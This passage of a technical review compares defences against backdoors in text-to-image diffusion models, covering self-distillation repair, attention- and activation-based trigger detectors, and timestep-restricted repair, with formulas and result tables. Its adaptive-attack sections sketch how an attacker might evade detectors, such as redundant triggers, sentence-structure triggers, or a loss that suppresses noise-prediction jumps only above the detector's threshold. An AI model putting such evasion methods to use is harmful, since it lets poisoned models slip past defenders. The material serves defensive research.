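- **Random words**, which the defender puts into the clean prompt in the trigger's place. The trigger's map then has to match theirs.

The black image fits best with the rest of the loss. The teacher's attention weights at each image position already add up to 1 without the trigger, so a student that matched all of them exactly would have nothing left to give to the trigger. (There is a little slack in practice, because Stable Diffusion fills up short prompts with padding tokens, and the trigger could take some of their share.)

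The noise target is harder to interpret, because the paper gives neither the mean of the noise nor its spread, nor does it explain whether each training step draws a new sample. Suppose each step does, with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The expected loss for a weight $M$ is then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(M-g)^2\big] = (M-\mu)^2 + \sigma^2$$

which is smallest at $M=\mu$. The noise averages out, and the student learns a flat map at height $\mu$. If $\mu$ is zero, this is the black image again, reached by a bumpier route. If $\mu$ is positive, the trigger keeps a little attention everywhere. That would break the link between a patch trigger and its corner, but a style trigger already spreads its attention over the whole image, so a flat map would hardly disturb it.

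Random words look like the weakest choice, even before any test. They are ordinary words that correspond to their own parts of the image, so the trigger stays connected to the image. The target also changes with each new word.

### Results on a patch and a style

The tests used the same model and two BadT2I backdoors (a patch and a black-and-white style) that Jha and colleagues used to test their latent masks. SKD-CAG trained for 75 epochs, less than half as many as either finetune reversal or Concept Erasure. People judged the images generated from 100 prompts. In the table, "SKD" means self-distillation with only the prediction loss.

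| Method | Patch: removal accuracy | Patch: CLIP-IQA | Style: removal accuracy | Style: CLIP-IQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned model, no defence | not reported | 0.6496 | not reported | 0.7016 |
| Finetune reversal | 97% | 0.6735 | 81% | 0.6374 |
| Concept Erasure | 20% | 0.5843 | 59% | 0.7139 |
| SKD | 97% | 0.6932 | 90% | 0.7046 |
| SKD-CAG, Gaussian noise | 100% | 0.6891 | 85% | 0.7135 |
| SKD-CAG, black image | 98% | 0.7071 | 93% | 0.7162 |
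| SKD-CAG, random words | 45% | 0.6677 | 76% | 0.7117 |

Self-distillation works on these two backdoors. Without an attention term, it matches finetune reversal on the patch backdoor and probably beats it on the style backdoor, although finetune reversal trains on the original images. The style result is more useful because Jha and colleagues only partly removed that backdoor with their masks and gave no figure for it.

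The best style result was 93 clean images out of 100, with a 95% confidence interval of about 86% to 97%. About 30 to 140 of every thousand triggered prompts could therefore still produce black and white images.

The attention term's contribution to removal is much less certain. It raises removal accuracy by at most three points on either backdoor. Even if SKD and the black-image variant removed the style equally well, independent tests of this size would show a gap of three or more images about half the time. The Gaussian variant did worse on the style than using no attention term (85% against 90%), but this gap could also be due to chance.

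A bad target makes the defence worse, though. With random words, removal of the patch fell from 97% to 45%, so leaving out the attention term would have worked far better. Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues report that redirecting the trigger's attention in this way was ineffective, but don't explain why. The random words may also have been in the teacher's prompt when it predicted the noise, in which case the targets of both losses would have kept changing.

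They recommend Gaussian noise for patches and the black image for styles. A defender who knows the trigger could follow this advice by running it once to see what it does. But the black image seems the better default, because it was within two points of the best result on the patch and had the highest CLIP-IQA score in both columns. On the patch, its CLIP-IQA score of 0.7071 is slightly above the 0.7023 that Jha and colleagues report for latent masks.

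The paper attributes the lower accuracy on the style to the backdoor being spread over the whole image. This may explain why scattering the trigger's attention helped less there, but it doesn't fully explain the lower accuracy. Plain SKD also did worse on the style than on the patch (90% against 97%), and the prediction loss weights all image positions equally.

### What attention alone can't remove

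Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues also varied the weight $\alpha$, apparently with the patch backdoor and the Gaussian target. Removal accuracy was 97% at 0.3, 100% at 0.5, 90% at 0.7 and 0% at 1. They report using 50 test prompts, which can't be right for all four figures because 97% of 50 isn't a whole number of images. Whatever the true number, the difference between 0.3 and 0.5 is a few images at most. A weight of 0.5 also doesn't mean that the two losses have equal influence, because noise predictions and attention weights are on different scales.

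The 0% result comes from setting $\alpha = 1$, which removes the prediction loss so that only the attention maps guide the training. The backdoor survived in every test image, so this setting was no better than leaving the model alone.

The reason is probably in the attention formula. The output of a cross-attention layer at position $(i,j)$ is

$$o(i,j) = \sum_{n} M^n(i,j)\,v_n$$

where $v_n$ is the value vector of token $n$. The attention loss constrains the weights $M^n$ but leaves the vectors $v_n$ free. When the trigger comes first, the text encoder can pass a trace of it into the vector for "castle". The image may stop drawing on the trigger's own tokens and still receive the signal through "castle", whose map is exactly as it should be. The poisoned U-Net then responds to that signal as before.

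Another explanation is that training never aligned the attention maps. The paper doesn't report the attention loss at the end of training, so the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations. Either way, normal-looking attention maps don't prove that a backdoor is gone. The prediction loss removes the backdoor, and the attention loss can at most guide that removal.

In a further experiment, Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues multiplied the attention loss by $t/T$ to give more weight to high timesteps, where the image gets its overall structure. The resulting images looked slightly better but kept traces of the backdoor, which the researchers present as a trade-off between image quality and backdoor removal. Their evidence is five example prompts, with no scores.

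The weighting changed the attention term's overall strength as well as its balance across timesteps. The factor $t/T$ averages one half, so it halved the term's strength. If the term is about the same size at all timesteps, an $\alpha$ of 0.5 becomes in effect an $\alpha$ of about 0.33. A fair test would have doubled the weighted loss to compensate.

Some evidence supports concentrating on high timesteps. The attack success rate of BadT2I's patch backdoor was 0% when Wang and colleagues trained it only on timesteps 0 to 400, and 100% when they trained it only on timesteps 400 to 1,000. The remaining traces are therefore unlikely to come from neglecting the low timesteps.

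### The effect on ordinary images

The main argument for the attention term is that it helps preserve the rest of the image. Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues report that plain SKD removes the patch but produces an image quite different from the original, whereas the Gaussian variant of SKD-CAG produces one close to what the unpoisoned model would have generated. A term that keeps each word attached to its part of the image would be expected to have this effect.

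The evidence for it is a handful of example pictures. CLIP-IQA scores can't confirm or refute it, since a sharp photograph of an empty hill could score as well as one with the castle on it. On the patch backdoor, SKD even scored slightly higher than the Gaussian variant (0.6932 versus 0.6891). The score is also a poor measure of backdoor removal. Concept Erasure left the style in 41 of 100 images and still scored 0.7139, higher than SKD.

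A direct measurement would have been easy. The defender can generate one image from the clean prompt with the poisoned model and another from the triggered prompt with the repaired model, using the same starting noise, and compute the distance between them. This needs no clean model, because the first image is what the teacher would produce.

As with the latent masks, there is no CLIP-IQA score for the never-poisoned model, and it is unclear whether the prompts used for the scores contained the trigger. The poisoned model's low score with the patch backdoor suggests that they did, since a stray patch would presumably lower the rating. If so, the table doesn't measure clean performance, which is a serious omission for a method whose loss doesn't protect clean prompts.

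Separate FID scores for clean and triggered prompts would have cleared this up. Wang and colleagues report such scores for the repair methods they tested, but they did not include SKD-CAG, and the only figures for it come from its inventors.

Those figures cover a single attack family, and the method's design suggests where it would fail. Rickrolling, for example, poisons the text encoder, so the U-Net never receives the castle, and training the U-Net alone could not bring it back. A defender would have to distil the encoder instead. Attackers can also target the repair itself. *It is Hard to Unlearn Dogged Backdoor Samples in Diffusion Models* presents a backdoor that exploits the incompleteness of common unlearning algorithms.

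### When the defender knows only part of the trigger

SKD-CAG depends on knowing the trigger, and Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues tested how well it works when the defender knows only part of it. Their patch backdoor used the trigger "New Trigger". They repeated the repair, with the Gaussian target, as if the defender knew only one of the two words.

| Words known to the defender | Removal accuracy | CLIP-IQA |
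|---|---|---|
| "New Trigger" | 100% | 0.6891 |
| "New" | 99% | 0.7045 |
| "Trigger" | 95% | 0.6961 |

This is encouraging, since methods that search for triggers often recover only a fragment. But the result probably depends on how the attacker trained the backdoor. If "New" alone partly activates the backdoor, the student's noise prediction differs from the teacher's, and training can reduce that difference. If the word has no effect on its own, the two predictions already nearly agree, so only the attention term acts on it. The paper doesn't report how often each word alone produced the patch before the repair.

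Attackers can deliberately make fragments of a trigger harmless, as Zhai and colleagues did with "I love diffusion". Against such a model, a defender who knew only "love" might achieve very little. Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues conclude that their method is very effective "in all practical scenarios", but one two-word trigger is weak evidence for such a broad claim.

Training on a fragment also has a drawback that the test could not detect with CLIP-IQA. "New" is a common word, and a model that has learned to ignore it may have trouble with "New York" or "a new car".

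Wang and colleagues extend their objection about EvilEdit's "beautiful dog" trigger to SKD-CAG, arguing that unlearning the trigger could stop the model from drawing the dog. This depends on which words the defender deletes from the teacher's prompt. If the defender deletes "beautiful dog", the teacher draws an empty field and the student learns to do the same. If the defender deletes only "beautiful", the teacher draws a dog, as the user wanted. The method could therefore in principle handle this kind of backdoor if the defender knows which part of the trigger describes what the user wants, but nobody has published a test of this.

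## Finding an unknown trigger from attention maps and neuron activations

The latent masks and the self-distillation repair both require a known trigger phrase. Someone who downloads a model usually doesn't know the trigger and can't find it by trying every word, because it can be any word, character or sentence. But the trigger has to affect the image through the model's layers, so a defender with the weights can monitor those layers while people use the model and may catch the trigger the first time it appears in a prompt.

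In *T2IShield*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) presented what they believe is the first detector of this kind for text-to-image models. T2IShield flags a suspicious prompt, searches it for the trigger, and edits the model so the trigger stops working.

### When the attention maps look alike

In a normal model, each word in the prompt "blonde man with glasses near beach" has its own cross-attention map. When Wang and colleagues added the trigger "latte" to this prompt in a model backdoored with VillanDiffusion, the maps of all the words took on a similar structure, which they call the Assimilation Phenomenon. They argue that the trigger can force a fixed picture only by suppressing the other words.

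The simpler of their two detectors, Frobenius Norm Threshold Truncation (FTT), measures how much the maps differ from their average. If $M^{(i)}$ is the map of token $i$, averaged over 50 denoising steps, and $\bar M$ is the mean of all $L$ maps, then

$$F = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\big\|M^{(i)}-\bar M\big\|_F$$

The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of squared entries. FTT flags a prompt when $F$ is below 2.5. One weakness is that $F$ probably falls as prompts get longer, since more tokens share the attention at each position. Wang and colleagues balanced the prompt lengths in the data they used to set the threshold, but a service can't balance the lengths of its users' prompts.

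The second detector, Covariance Discriminant Analysis (CDA), compresses each map into a vector of 20 numbers by principal component analysis (PCA). It subtracts the average vector from each one and stacks the results as the rows of a matrix $X$, with one row per token. The covariance matrix then describes how the 20 numbers vary together across the tokens:

$$C = \frac{X^{\top}X}{L-1}$$

A linear classifier separates triggered from clean prompts using the matrix logarithm of $C$. The description suggests that the PCA runs on each prompt separately. If so, the 20 coordinates are uncorrelated by construction and $C$ is zero off its diagonal, so the classifier uses only how much the maps vary along each direction. The maps of a ten-token prompt vary along at most nine directions, so at least 11 diagonal entries are zero, and the logarithm of zero is undefined. The method needs a fix, such as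 adding a small constant, but the paper doesn't mention one.

CDA also needs labelled examples. Wang and colleagues trained it on 3,000 clean prompts and 3,000 triggered ones, then tested it on eight new triggers with new targets. Training and testing used the same two attacks, Rickrolling and VillanDiffusion. In the results below, precision is the share of flagged prompts that contain a trigger, recall is the share of triggered prompts that the detector flags, and F1 combines the two.

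| Detector | Attack | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTT | Rickrolling | 92.5% | 97.8% | 95.0% |
| FTT | VillanDiffusion | 66.1% | 95.8% | 78.0% |
| CDA | Rickrolling | 96.6% | 85.8% | 90.8% |
| CDA | VillanDiffusion | 80.2% | 95.0% | 86.9% |

Half of the test prompts contained a trigger, so precision was much higher than it would be in ordinary use. If the split was also even within each attack, FTT flagged about 49% of the clean prompts given to the VillanDiffusion models and 8% of those given to the Rickrolling models, while CDA flagged about 23% and 3%. CDA also did worse on an attack it hadn't seen, catching 67.6% of Rickrolling prompts when trained only on VillanDiffusion, compared with 85.8% when trained on both.

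Some backdoors don't cause assimilation. Chew and colleagues found none in a model backdoored through Textual Inversion, so they expect T2IShield to miss that attack.

### From a flagged prompt to an edited model

T2IShield finds the trigger by binary search. It generates an image from the first half of the flagged prompt and compares it with the original image. If the two are similar enough, the search continues in that half. Otherwise it tries the second half, and if neither half reproduces the image, it treats the prompt as a false alarm. Using CLIP to measure similarity, with a threshold of 0.85, Wang and colleagues report an F1 score of 0.86 on 1,000 triggered and 1,000 clean prompts.

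T2IShield's search, which splits the prompt in half and compares the resulting images with the original, works if the trigger always produces the same picture. With a patch backdoor, half the prompt produces a different scene with the same patch, so the images may not be similar enough to reveal the trigger. T2IShield would then clear a prompt that its detector had correctly flagged. The search may also miss a trigger such as "I love diffusion" if the split falls inside the phrase, because the fragments may not activate the backdoor.

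Once the search finds a trigger, Wang and colleagues treat it as a concept to erase. They tested two editing methods, ReFACT, which changes the text encoder, and UCE, which changes the cross-attention weights. Both try to make the trigger equivalent to an empty prompt. The table averages their results over eight triggers per attack, with 100 prompts for each trigger. Similarity is the CLIP similarity between the images generated from the same prompt with and without the trigger.

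| Attack | Editing method | Attack success rate | Similarity to clean image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling | None | 95% | 0.51 |
| Rickrolling | UCE | 0% | 0.53 |
| Rickrolling | ReFACT | 0% | 0.90 |
| VillanDiffusion | None | 99% | 0.50 |
| VillanDiffusion | UCE | 41% | 0.53 |
| VillanDiffusion | ReFACT | 1% | 0.80 |

ReFACT is clearly better than UCE. UCE stopped every Rickrolling trigger, but its images were hardly closer to the clean ones than the attacker's were. Against VillanDiffusion, UCE left three triggers ("coffee", "mignneko" and "kitty") working every time. Wang and colleagues suspect that a meaningless token is easier to represent in the text encoder than in cross-attention.

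They don't report image quality on clean prompts after editing, although several of the triggers, such as "coffee", are words that users need. Each mistake in the search could make the model lose the meaning of another harmless word. The success rates apply only when the search finds the right trigger. Some later backdoors are also designed to survive concept erasure.

T2IShield doesn't have to catch every use of a trigger, because once it has found the trigger, a successful edit protects against all later uses, including those by people who download the repaired file. The method is also fast enough to be practical. On an RTX 3080 graphics card, the search took 39 seconds and a ReFACT edit took 63 seconds, and both are needed only for flagged prompts.

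### Activations in the first denoising step

*Efficient Input-level Backdoor Defense on Text-to-Image Synthesis via Neuron Activation Variation* (Zhai, Li and colleagues, 2025) argues that T2IShield relies on the assumption that the trigger determines the whole image, which the paper calls Trigger Dominance. This assumption is false when the backdoor only adds a patch or swaps an object, because the other words still shape most of the image. The paper's detector, NaviT2I, measures how much the activations inside the denoiser depend on each word.

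To see whether triggers stand out, Zhai and colleagues masked one token at a time in four backdoored models and recorded how the share of active neurons changed. Masking a trigger token usually caused a larger change than masking an ordinary one. This difference was greatest in the first few steps, and it was smaller for BadT2I and EvilEdit than for Rickrolling and VillanDiffusion.

They also give a theoretical reason to look at the early steps. For a well-trained model, they bound the difference between the noise predictions for two prompts $c$ and $c'$:

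$$\big\|\epsilon(x_t,t,c)-\epsilon(x_t,t,c')\big\|_2 \le O\!\left(\frac{1}{\alpha}\,e^{-1/(2\sigma_t^2)}\right)$$

Here $\sigma_t$ is the noise level, and $\alpha$ is larger when the match between image and prompt is less certain. The bound shrinks extremely fast as the noise falls. The theorem applies to any two prompts, so it doesn't explain why a trigger should have more effect than another word. In a separate experiment, Zhai and colleagues switched prompts partway through generation. The image followed the earlier prompt even when it was used for fewer of the 50 steps than the later one.

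NaviT2I therefore runs only the first step. It replaces each content word in turn with a padding token, skipping words such as "a" and "in", and adds up the changes over the layers:

$$\delta(c,c_k)=\sum_{\ell}\frac{1}{N_\ell}\big\|A_\ell(c)-A_\ell(c_k)\big\|_1$$

$A_\ell$ holds the $N_\ell$ activations of layer $\ell$, and $c_k$ is the prompt with the $k$-th content word masked. In convolutional layers, the method first averages over the image positions. It then divides by the distance between the two encoded prompts, because removing an important word ought to change the activations a lot:

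$$V_k=\frac{\delta(c,c_k)}{\|T(c)-T(c_k)\|_2},\qquad S(c)=\frac{\max_k V_k}{\operatorname{mean}(V')}$$

$T$ is the text encoder, and $V'$ leaves out the values at or above the 75th percentile. A high score $S$ means that one word affects the denoiser far more than its effect on the encoded prompt would suggest.

The defender sets the threshold using only clean prompts, by fitting a normal distribution to their scores, and flags any prompt that scores above $\mu+1.2\sigma$. If clean scores were normally distributed, this would flag 11.5% of clean prompts, but the actual rate evidently varies between models. On one VillanDiffusion model, NaviT2I correctly classified 98.9% of a test set split evenly between clean and backdoored prompts, so it flagged at most 2.2% of the clean ones.

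### A trigger and a harmless word

This example compares two prompts in the same model, "latte dog in a field" and "origami dog in a field". "Latte" is the trigger for a fixed picture. "Origami" is an uncommon word, but its effect is legitimate because it changes the look of the whole dog. The numbers below are invented to show how the scores work.

| Token | Map distance with "latte" | $V_k$ with "latte" | Map distance with "origami" | $V_k$ with "origami" |
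|---|---|---|---|---|
| latte / origami | 2.1 | 0.060 | 1.6 | 0.060 |
| dog | 1.9 | 0.012 | 2.9 | 0.030 |
| in | 1.6 | skipped | 2.1 | skipped |
| a | 1.6 | skipped | 2.0 | skipped |
| field | 1.8 | 0.008 | 3.1 | 0.020 |
| Score of the prompt | 1.8 | 6.0 | 2.3 | 2.4 |

When the prompt contains "latte", all five attention maps are close to their average. The FTT score is 1.8, below the threshold of 2.5, so T2IShield flags the prompt, but the score doesn't identify the word responsible. T2IShield then tests "latte dog", followed by "latte" alone. Both produce the attacker's picture again, so the search stops at "latte". NaviT2I identifies the same word directly, because the value for "latte" is six times the mean of 0.010 for "dog" and "field".

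FTT also flags the origami prompt, because the map for "origami" is spread over the image much like the maps for "in" and "a". The binary search may correct this mistake. "Origami dog" gives a similar picture, but "origami" alone might give a paper crane and "dog" alone a real dog, in which case the search would find no trigger.

NaviT2I has no such second check. If clean prompts score 1.6 on average with a standard deviation of 0.5, the threshold is 2.2 and NaviT2I blocks the origami prompt. Dividing by the change in the encoded prompt should usually prevent such false alarms, because removing "origami" changes the meaning a lot. The risk is greater for a word that has little effect on the encoded prompt but a strong effect on the denoiser. For example, if someone fine-tuned the model to draw their own dog when the prompt contains a made-up name, that name would work much like a trigger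 inside the model.

The main tests of NaviT2I used MS-COCO captions, which mostly describe everyday scenes, so the results give little evidence of how often unusual words cause false alarms.

### How well NaviT2I works

Zhai and colleagues tested eight backdoors in Stable Diffusion v1.4. Half of the prompts in each test contained the trigger, so guessing would give an accuracy of 50%.

| Attack and trigger | CDA, AUROC | NaviT2I, AUROC | NaviT2I, accuracy |
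|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling, replaced description | 0.941 | 0.999 | 91.2% |
| Rickrolling, changed style | 0.802 | 0.998 | 91.8% |
| BadT2I patch, zero-width space | 0.621 | 0.970 | 91.4% |
| BadT2I patch, "I like this photo." | 0.707 | 0.897 | 79.2% |
| VillanDiffusion, "kitty" | 0.926 | 0.989 | 94.5% |
| VillanDiffusion, "mignneko" | 0.980 | 0.999 | 98.9% |
| Personalisation, "* car" | 0.685 | 0.998 | 95.6% |
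| EvilEdit, "beautiful cat" | 0.578 | 0.855 | 71.7% |
| Average | 0.780 | 0.963 | 89.3% |

The personalisation attack teaches the model to draw a chow chow when the prompt contains "* car". For this attack and EvilEdit, Zhai and colleagues kept only the triggered prompts that produced the target.

NaviT2I did better than CDA on all eight backdoors, and the gap was widest where the trigger changes only part of the image. EvilEdit remains difficult, with NaviT2I classifying only 71.7% of the prompts correctly.

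Unlike T2IShield, which needs a U-Net's attention maps, NaviT2I can also run on diffusion transformers. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, it scored 0.999 on Rickrolling backdoors that replace the description and 0.828 on those that change the style. But Rickrolling poisons the text encoder, so this test doesn't show whether NaviT2I can find a backdoor planted in the transformer itself.

NaviT2I needs about seven passes through the denoiser for an MS-COCO caption, which has about six content words, compared with the 50 steps of a full generation. On an RTX 3090, NaviT2I took 1.24 seconds per prompt and T2IShield about 7.5. This comparison is a little unfair to T2IShield, because it spends nearly all of that time generating an image that the user of a clean prompt wants anyway. T2IShield's check itself takes less than 0.04 seconds by Wang and colleagues' measurements. NaviT2I's passes are mostly extra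 work, and they increase with the number of content words.

For their adaptive attacks, Zhai and colleagues looked for triggers that don't depend on one conspicuous token. BadT2I's sentence trigger lowered the AUROC to 0.897, but the backdoor also activated on 7% of clean prompts. They then tried to train BadT2I to respond to text in the style of the Bible. The backdoor activated on only 28.5% of triggered prompts and on 16.3% of clean ones, so they didn't count the attack as successful. They also report that NaviT2I remained effective against a backdoor trained with an extra loss term to keep its activation changes consistent.

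None of the triggers in that comparison was redundant. If an attacker repeated the trigger in the prompt, masking one copy would leave another active, and the activations might hardly change.

NaviT2I blocks prompts without changing the model, so the backdoor remains. A repair could start from the token NaviT2I scores highest, but for a trigger of several tokens this would be only a fragment. The self-distillation repair handled trigger fragments in the one test that used them.

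### Later detectors

The group behind T2IShield moved on to how attention changes over time. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Attention Analysis for Backdoor Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, studied the token that marks the end of the prompt, which carries a summary of the whole text. In clean prompts, its attention map usually changes faster than the average of the other maps. In triggered prompts, it changes more slowly. Their simpler detector, DAA-I, adds up this difference over a few steps:

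$$\sum_{j=t}^{t+s}\Big(\Delta_L^{\,j}-\overline{\Delta^{\,j}}\Big),\qquad \Delta_i^{\,j}=\big\|M_i^{\,j+1}-M_i^{\,j}\big\|_F$$

$L$ is the end token, and the bar denotes the average over the other tokens. The method treats a low total as suspicious. A second version, DAA-S, also models how the maps influence each other. Over five attacks, the method reached an average F1 of 79.5% and an AUROC of 0.877.

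The best published figures for an attention-based detector over a comparable range of attacks seem to belong to SET, from Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Exposes the Trigger*. SET disturbs the attention on purpose. It multiplies the attention scores by a factor $\lambda$ before the softmax and measures how much the layer's output changes:

$$R^{\lambda}=\text{softmax}(\lambda S)\,V,\qquad D(\lambda)=\text{MSE}\big(R^{\lambda},R^{1}\big)$$

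Here $S$ is the matrix of attention scores and $V$ contains the value vectors. A factor of 0.2 flattens the attention, while a factor of 20 concentrates it on the leading tokens. SET uses five factors over the first five denoising steps. It learns the normal pattern of responses from 1,000 clean prompts and draws a boundary around it. It then classifies a prompt as triggered if its responses fall outside that boundary.

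Li and colleagues prove that the average responses of clean and triggered prompts separate when $\lambda$ is close to 1, if the two groups differ in how sensitive they are to scaling. The proof assumes much of what a defender would want to know, and the scaling factors SET uses (0.2, 0.3, 7, 10 and 20) are far from 1, so the case for the method depends on the experiments.

| Attack | CDA, AUROC | DAA-S, AUROC | NaviT2I, AUROC | SET, AUROC | SET, accuracy |
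|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling | 0.999 | 0.960 | 0.999 | 0.996 | 97.9% |
| VillanDiffusion | 0.961 | 0.820 | 0.995 | 0.996 | 96.9% |
| BadT2I | 0.998 | 0.973 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 99.3% |
| EvilEdit | 0.450 | 0.766 | 0.708 | 0.834 | 65.1% |
| IBA | 0.055 | 0.783 | 0.549 | 0.929 | 64.9% |
| Average | 0.693 | 0.860 | 0.850 | 0.951 | 84.8% |

IBA poisons the text encoder and uses sentence structure as its trigger. For instance, "The child drew on big paper at table" might be harmless while "The child at table drew on big paper" activates the backdoor. NaviT2I performs close to chance on this attack. Zhai and colleagues had found such implicit triggers hard to plant, but they had only tried poisoning the diffusion process.

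CDA's score of 0.055 on IBA is far worse than guessing, which means it ranks almost every triggered prompt as less suspicious than the clean ones. IBA's training includes a term meant to hide the traces that detectors use, and this term may make triggered prompts look more normal than clean ones. A detector that also flagged unusually normal prompts might catch the attack.

SET's accuracy on IBA is only 64.9% despite an AUROC of 0.929. It ranks most prompts correctly, but its decision boundary is in the wrong place, and a defender without triggered examples can't easily tell where to move it. The EvilEdit score may also be inflated, because all the triggered prompts were about cats while the clean ones were random captions, so a detector could score higher just by recognising cats. Zhai and colleagues had used cat prompts for both groups.

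The two sets of tests also gave different results for CDA on BadT2I. Li and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.998, whereas Zhai and colleagues measured 0.621 and 0.707 with two different triggers. Both used Stable Diffusion v1.4 and MS-COCO captions. CDA has to learn from triggered examples, so different training data could explain the gap, but neither paper establishes the cause.

SET scores the prompt as a whole and doesn't identify the trigger, so a defender who wants to repair the model still has to search for it. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models*, both detect triggered prompts and locate the trigger. They train a small model on clean prompts to predict how attention, latents and noise predictions change from one step to the next, and they flag prompts that depart from the prediction. They then replace each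 token with several words that carry little meaning and look for the replacement that reduces this departure most. They report better detection and localisation than earlier methods, but the five attacks they test don't include a sentence-structure trigger, which has no single token for a repair method to target.

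## Restricting training to chosen timesteps and image regions

Finding the exact trigger is hard when it spans several tokens, and a wrong guess can make the model unlearn a harmless word. A defender does not need to identify the trigger if they have one prompt that activates the backdoor and know roughly at which timesteps it acts. They can retrain the model on the whole prompt, including the trigger, at those timesteps only. Wang and colleagues' *Backdoor Sentinel* presents TNC-Defense, which repairs models this way and gets both the prompt and the timesteps from its grey-box detector.

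### Jumps in the noise prediction

TNC stands for temporal noise consistency, which is the mean squared difference between the noise predictions at two adjacent timesteps:

$$\text{TNC}_t(c) = \text{MSE}\big(\hat\epsilon_t(c),\,\hat\epsilon_{t-1}(c)\big)$$

Despite the name, a high value means the predictions are inconsistent. In ordinary generation, the latent changes little from one step to the next, so the predictions change little too. Wang and colleagues argue that a triggered prompt forces the model to leave this gradual path and move towards the backdoor target, and that the prediction changes sharply at the step where this happens. They base this on curves from 500 clean and 500 triggered prompts for each of four attacks.

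A jump is not mathematically necessary, though. EvilEdit makes the cross-attention layers process "beautiful dog" as "zebra", and a model can draw a zebra without a jump. This may be one reason EvilEdit is among the hardest attacks for the detector to catch.

The auditor first measures the mean $\mu_t$ and standard deviation $\sigma_t$ of the TNC at each timestep on 500 clean samples. The threshold is

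$$\tau_t = \mu_t + k_t\sigma_t,\qquad k_t = k_{\min} + (k_{\max}-k_{\min})\,\frac{\sigma_{\max}-\sigma_t}{\sigma_{\max}-\sigma_{\min}}$$

with $k_{\min}=2.5$ and $k_{\max}=6$. (The published formula also adds a tiny constant to avoid division by zero.) The detector checks the first 30 of 50 generation steps, and $\sigma_{\min}$ and $\sigma_{\max}$ are the extremes within that window. One reading above the threshold is enough to flag the prompt.

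Suppose, using invented numbers, that the standard deviation is 0.010 at the noisiest step and 0.002 at the least noisy step. The adaptive threshold is then 0.025 above the mean at the noisiest step and 0.012 above it at the least noisy. A fixed threshold of three standard deviations would be 0.030 and 0.006 above the mean, so the adaptive one is stricter early in generation and more lenient later.

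It is a little surprising that this helps, because measuring in standard deviations should already account for the different spreads. The calm steps probably need a larger multiple because a few ordinary prompts cause jumps there that are far bigger than expected from the standard deviation.

### Detection by attack

Wang and colleagues tested five backdoors in Stable Diffusion v1.4, and half of the prompts contained a trigger. NaviT2I performed best among the earlier detectors they ran.

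| Attack | NaviT2I, accuracy | TNC, accuracy | TNC, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadT2I patch, single token | 91.4% | 93.8% | 0.967 |
| BadT2I patch, sentence | 74.5% | 91.2% | 0.958 |
| EvilEdit, "beautiful dog" | 63.4% | 74.4% | 0.804 |
| VillanDiffusion | 93.9% | 96.2% | 1.000 |
| Personalisation, "<dog-toy>" | 52.7% | 74.9% | 0.813 |
| Average | 75.1% | 86.1% | 0.908 |

The headline gain of 11 points is the difference between the two averages. It comes almost entirely from the sentence trigger, EvilEdit and the personalisation attack. Wang and colleagues attribute the gain on the personalisation attack to the fact that its backdoor mainly disturbs the middle and later steps, while NaviT2I compares activations only in the first step.

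The detector still gets about one prompt in four wrong on EvilEdit and on the personalisation attack. The clean prompts for these tests contained no dogs, so the results don't show how often the detector would flag an ordinary request for a picture of a dog.

Accuracy on the single-token backdoor stayed between 93% and 97% when the number of generation steps varied from 20 to 500, and changing the sampler made little difference. On SDXL, a larger version of Stable Diffusion, average accuracy over four attacks fell to 78.5%, with EvilEdit at 66.4%.

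Stable Diffusion 3 Medium is a transformer that predicts a velocity instead of the noise, so for this model Wang and colleagues measured changes in the latent itself. This gave an accuracy of 76.7% and 85.4% on the two BadT2I backdoors. NaviT2I scored about 51% on both, no better than guessing. It had earlier succeeded on a diffusion transformer where all the backdoors were in the text encoder.

The check adds little computation, because generation produces the noise predictions anyway. Wang and colleagues report about 8.3 denoising steps per detection. This figure presumably covers only flagged prompts, since the detector must check all 30 steps in the window before clearing a prompt.

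### Attempts to hide the jumps

An attacker who knows about the detector can train the backdoored model to avoid jumps. Wang and colleagues tried this by adding a penalty to the attacker's loss:

$$L_{\text{attack}} = L_{\text{backdoor}} + \alpha\sum_t \|\hat\epsilon_t-\hat\epsilon_{t-1}\|^2$$

Detection got worse as $\alpha$ increased, but image quality also fell, with and without the trigger. A user who measured image quality before accepting the model would probably notice the drop.

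This attack pushes all differences between adjacent predictions towards zero, including those that normal denoising requires. A more careful attacker would penalise only the part of a difference that exceeds the threshold, $\max(0,\text{TNC}_t-\tau_t)$, and only on triggered prompts. The attacker can estimate $\tau_t$ by running clean prompts through their own model. This version should do much less damage to ordinary images, but Wang and colleagues didn't test it.

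An attacker could also try to evade the detector by planting the backdoor only at the low timesteps, which the detector doesn't check. When Wang and colleagues tried this with BadT2I, its patch never appeared. They conclude that these steps only refine details and can't carry a backdoor. That is plausible for a patch or a swapped object, but a target made of fine detail, such as a faint texture, might still work.

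The detector's baseline was measured at a guidance scale of 7.5 and worked badly when users chose other values, because the guidance scale affects the size of the noise predictions. The remedy is to measure a separate baseline for each guidance scale that the service allows.

### Repairing the model without finding the trigger

The repair, TNC-Detox, starts from a single flagged prompt. A language model, DeepSeek-R1, writes 100 longer versions of it by adding scenery or objects before or after the original text. It is instructed to leave the original words unchanged, so every version contains the trigger even though the defender doesn't know which words form it.

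If a trigger works only at the start of the prompt, as "I love diffusion" did in one model, the extra text should go only at the end.

Each of the 100 prompts then goes to two models. The compromised model produces an image with the backdoor target, and a reference model produces a normal one. The defender picks a timestep $t$ from the repair window and adds the same noise $\epsilon$ to both images, which gives $x_{\text{poison},t}$ and $x_{\text{ref},t}$. Write $\hat\epsilon_{\text{ref}}$ and $\hat\epsilon_{\text{poison}}$ for the compromised model's noise predictions on these two noisy images, both with the triggered prompt. Training uses two losses:

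$$L_{\text{ref}} = \big\|\hat\epsilon_{\text{ref}}-\epsilon\big\|^2$$

$$L_{\text{decouple}} = \cos\big(\hat\epsilon_{\text{ref}},\ \hat\epsilon_{\text{poison}}\big)$$

$$L = L_{\text{ref}} + \lambda L_{\text{decouple}},\qquad \lambda = 0.1$$

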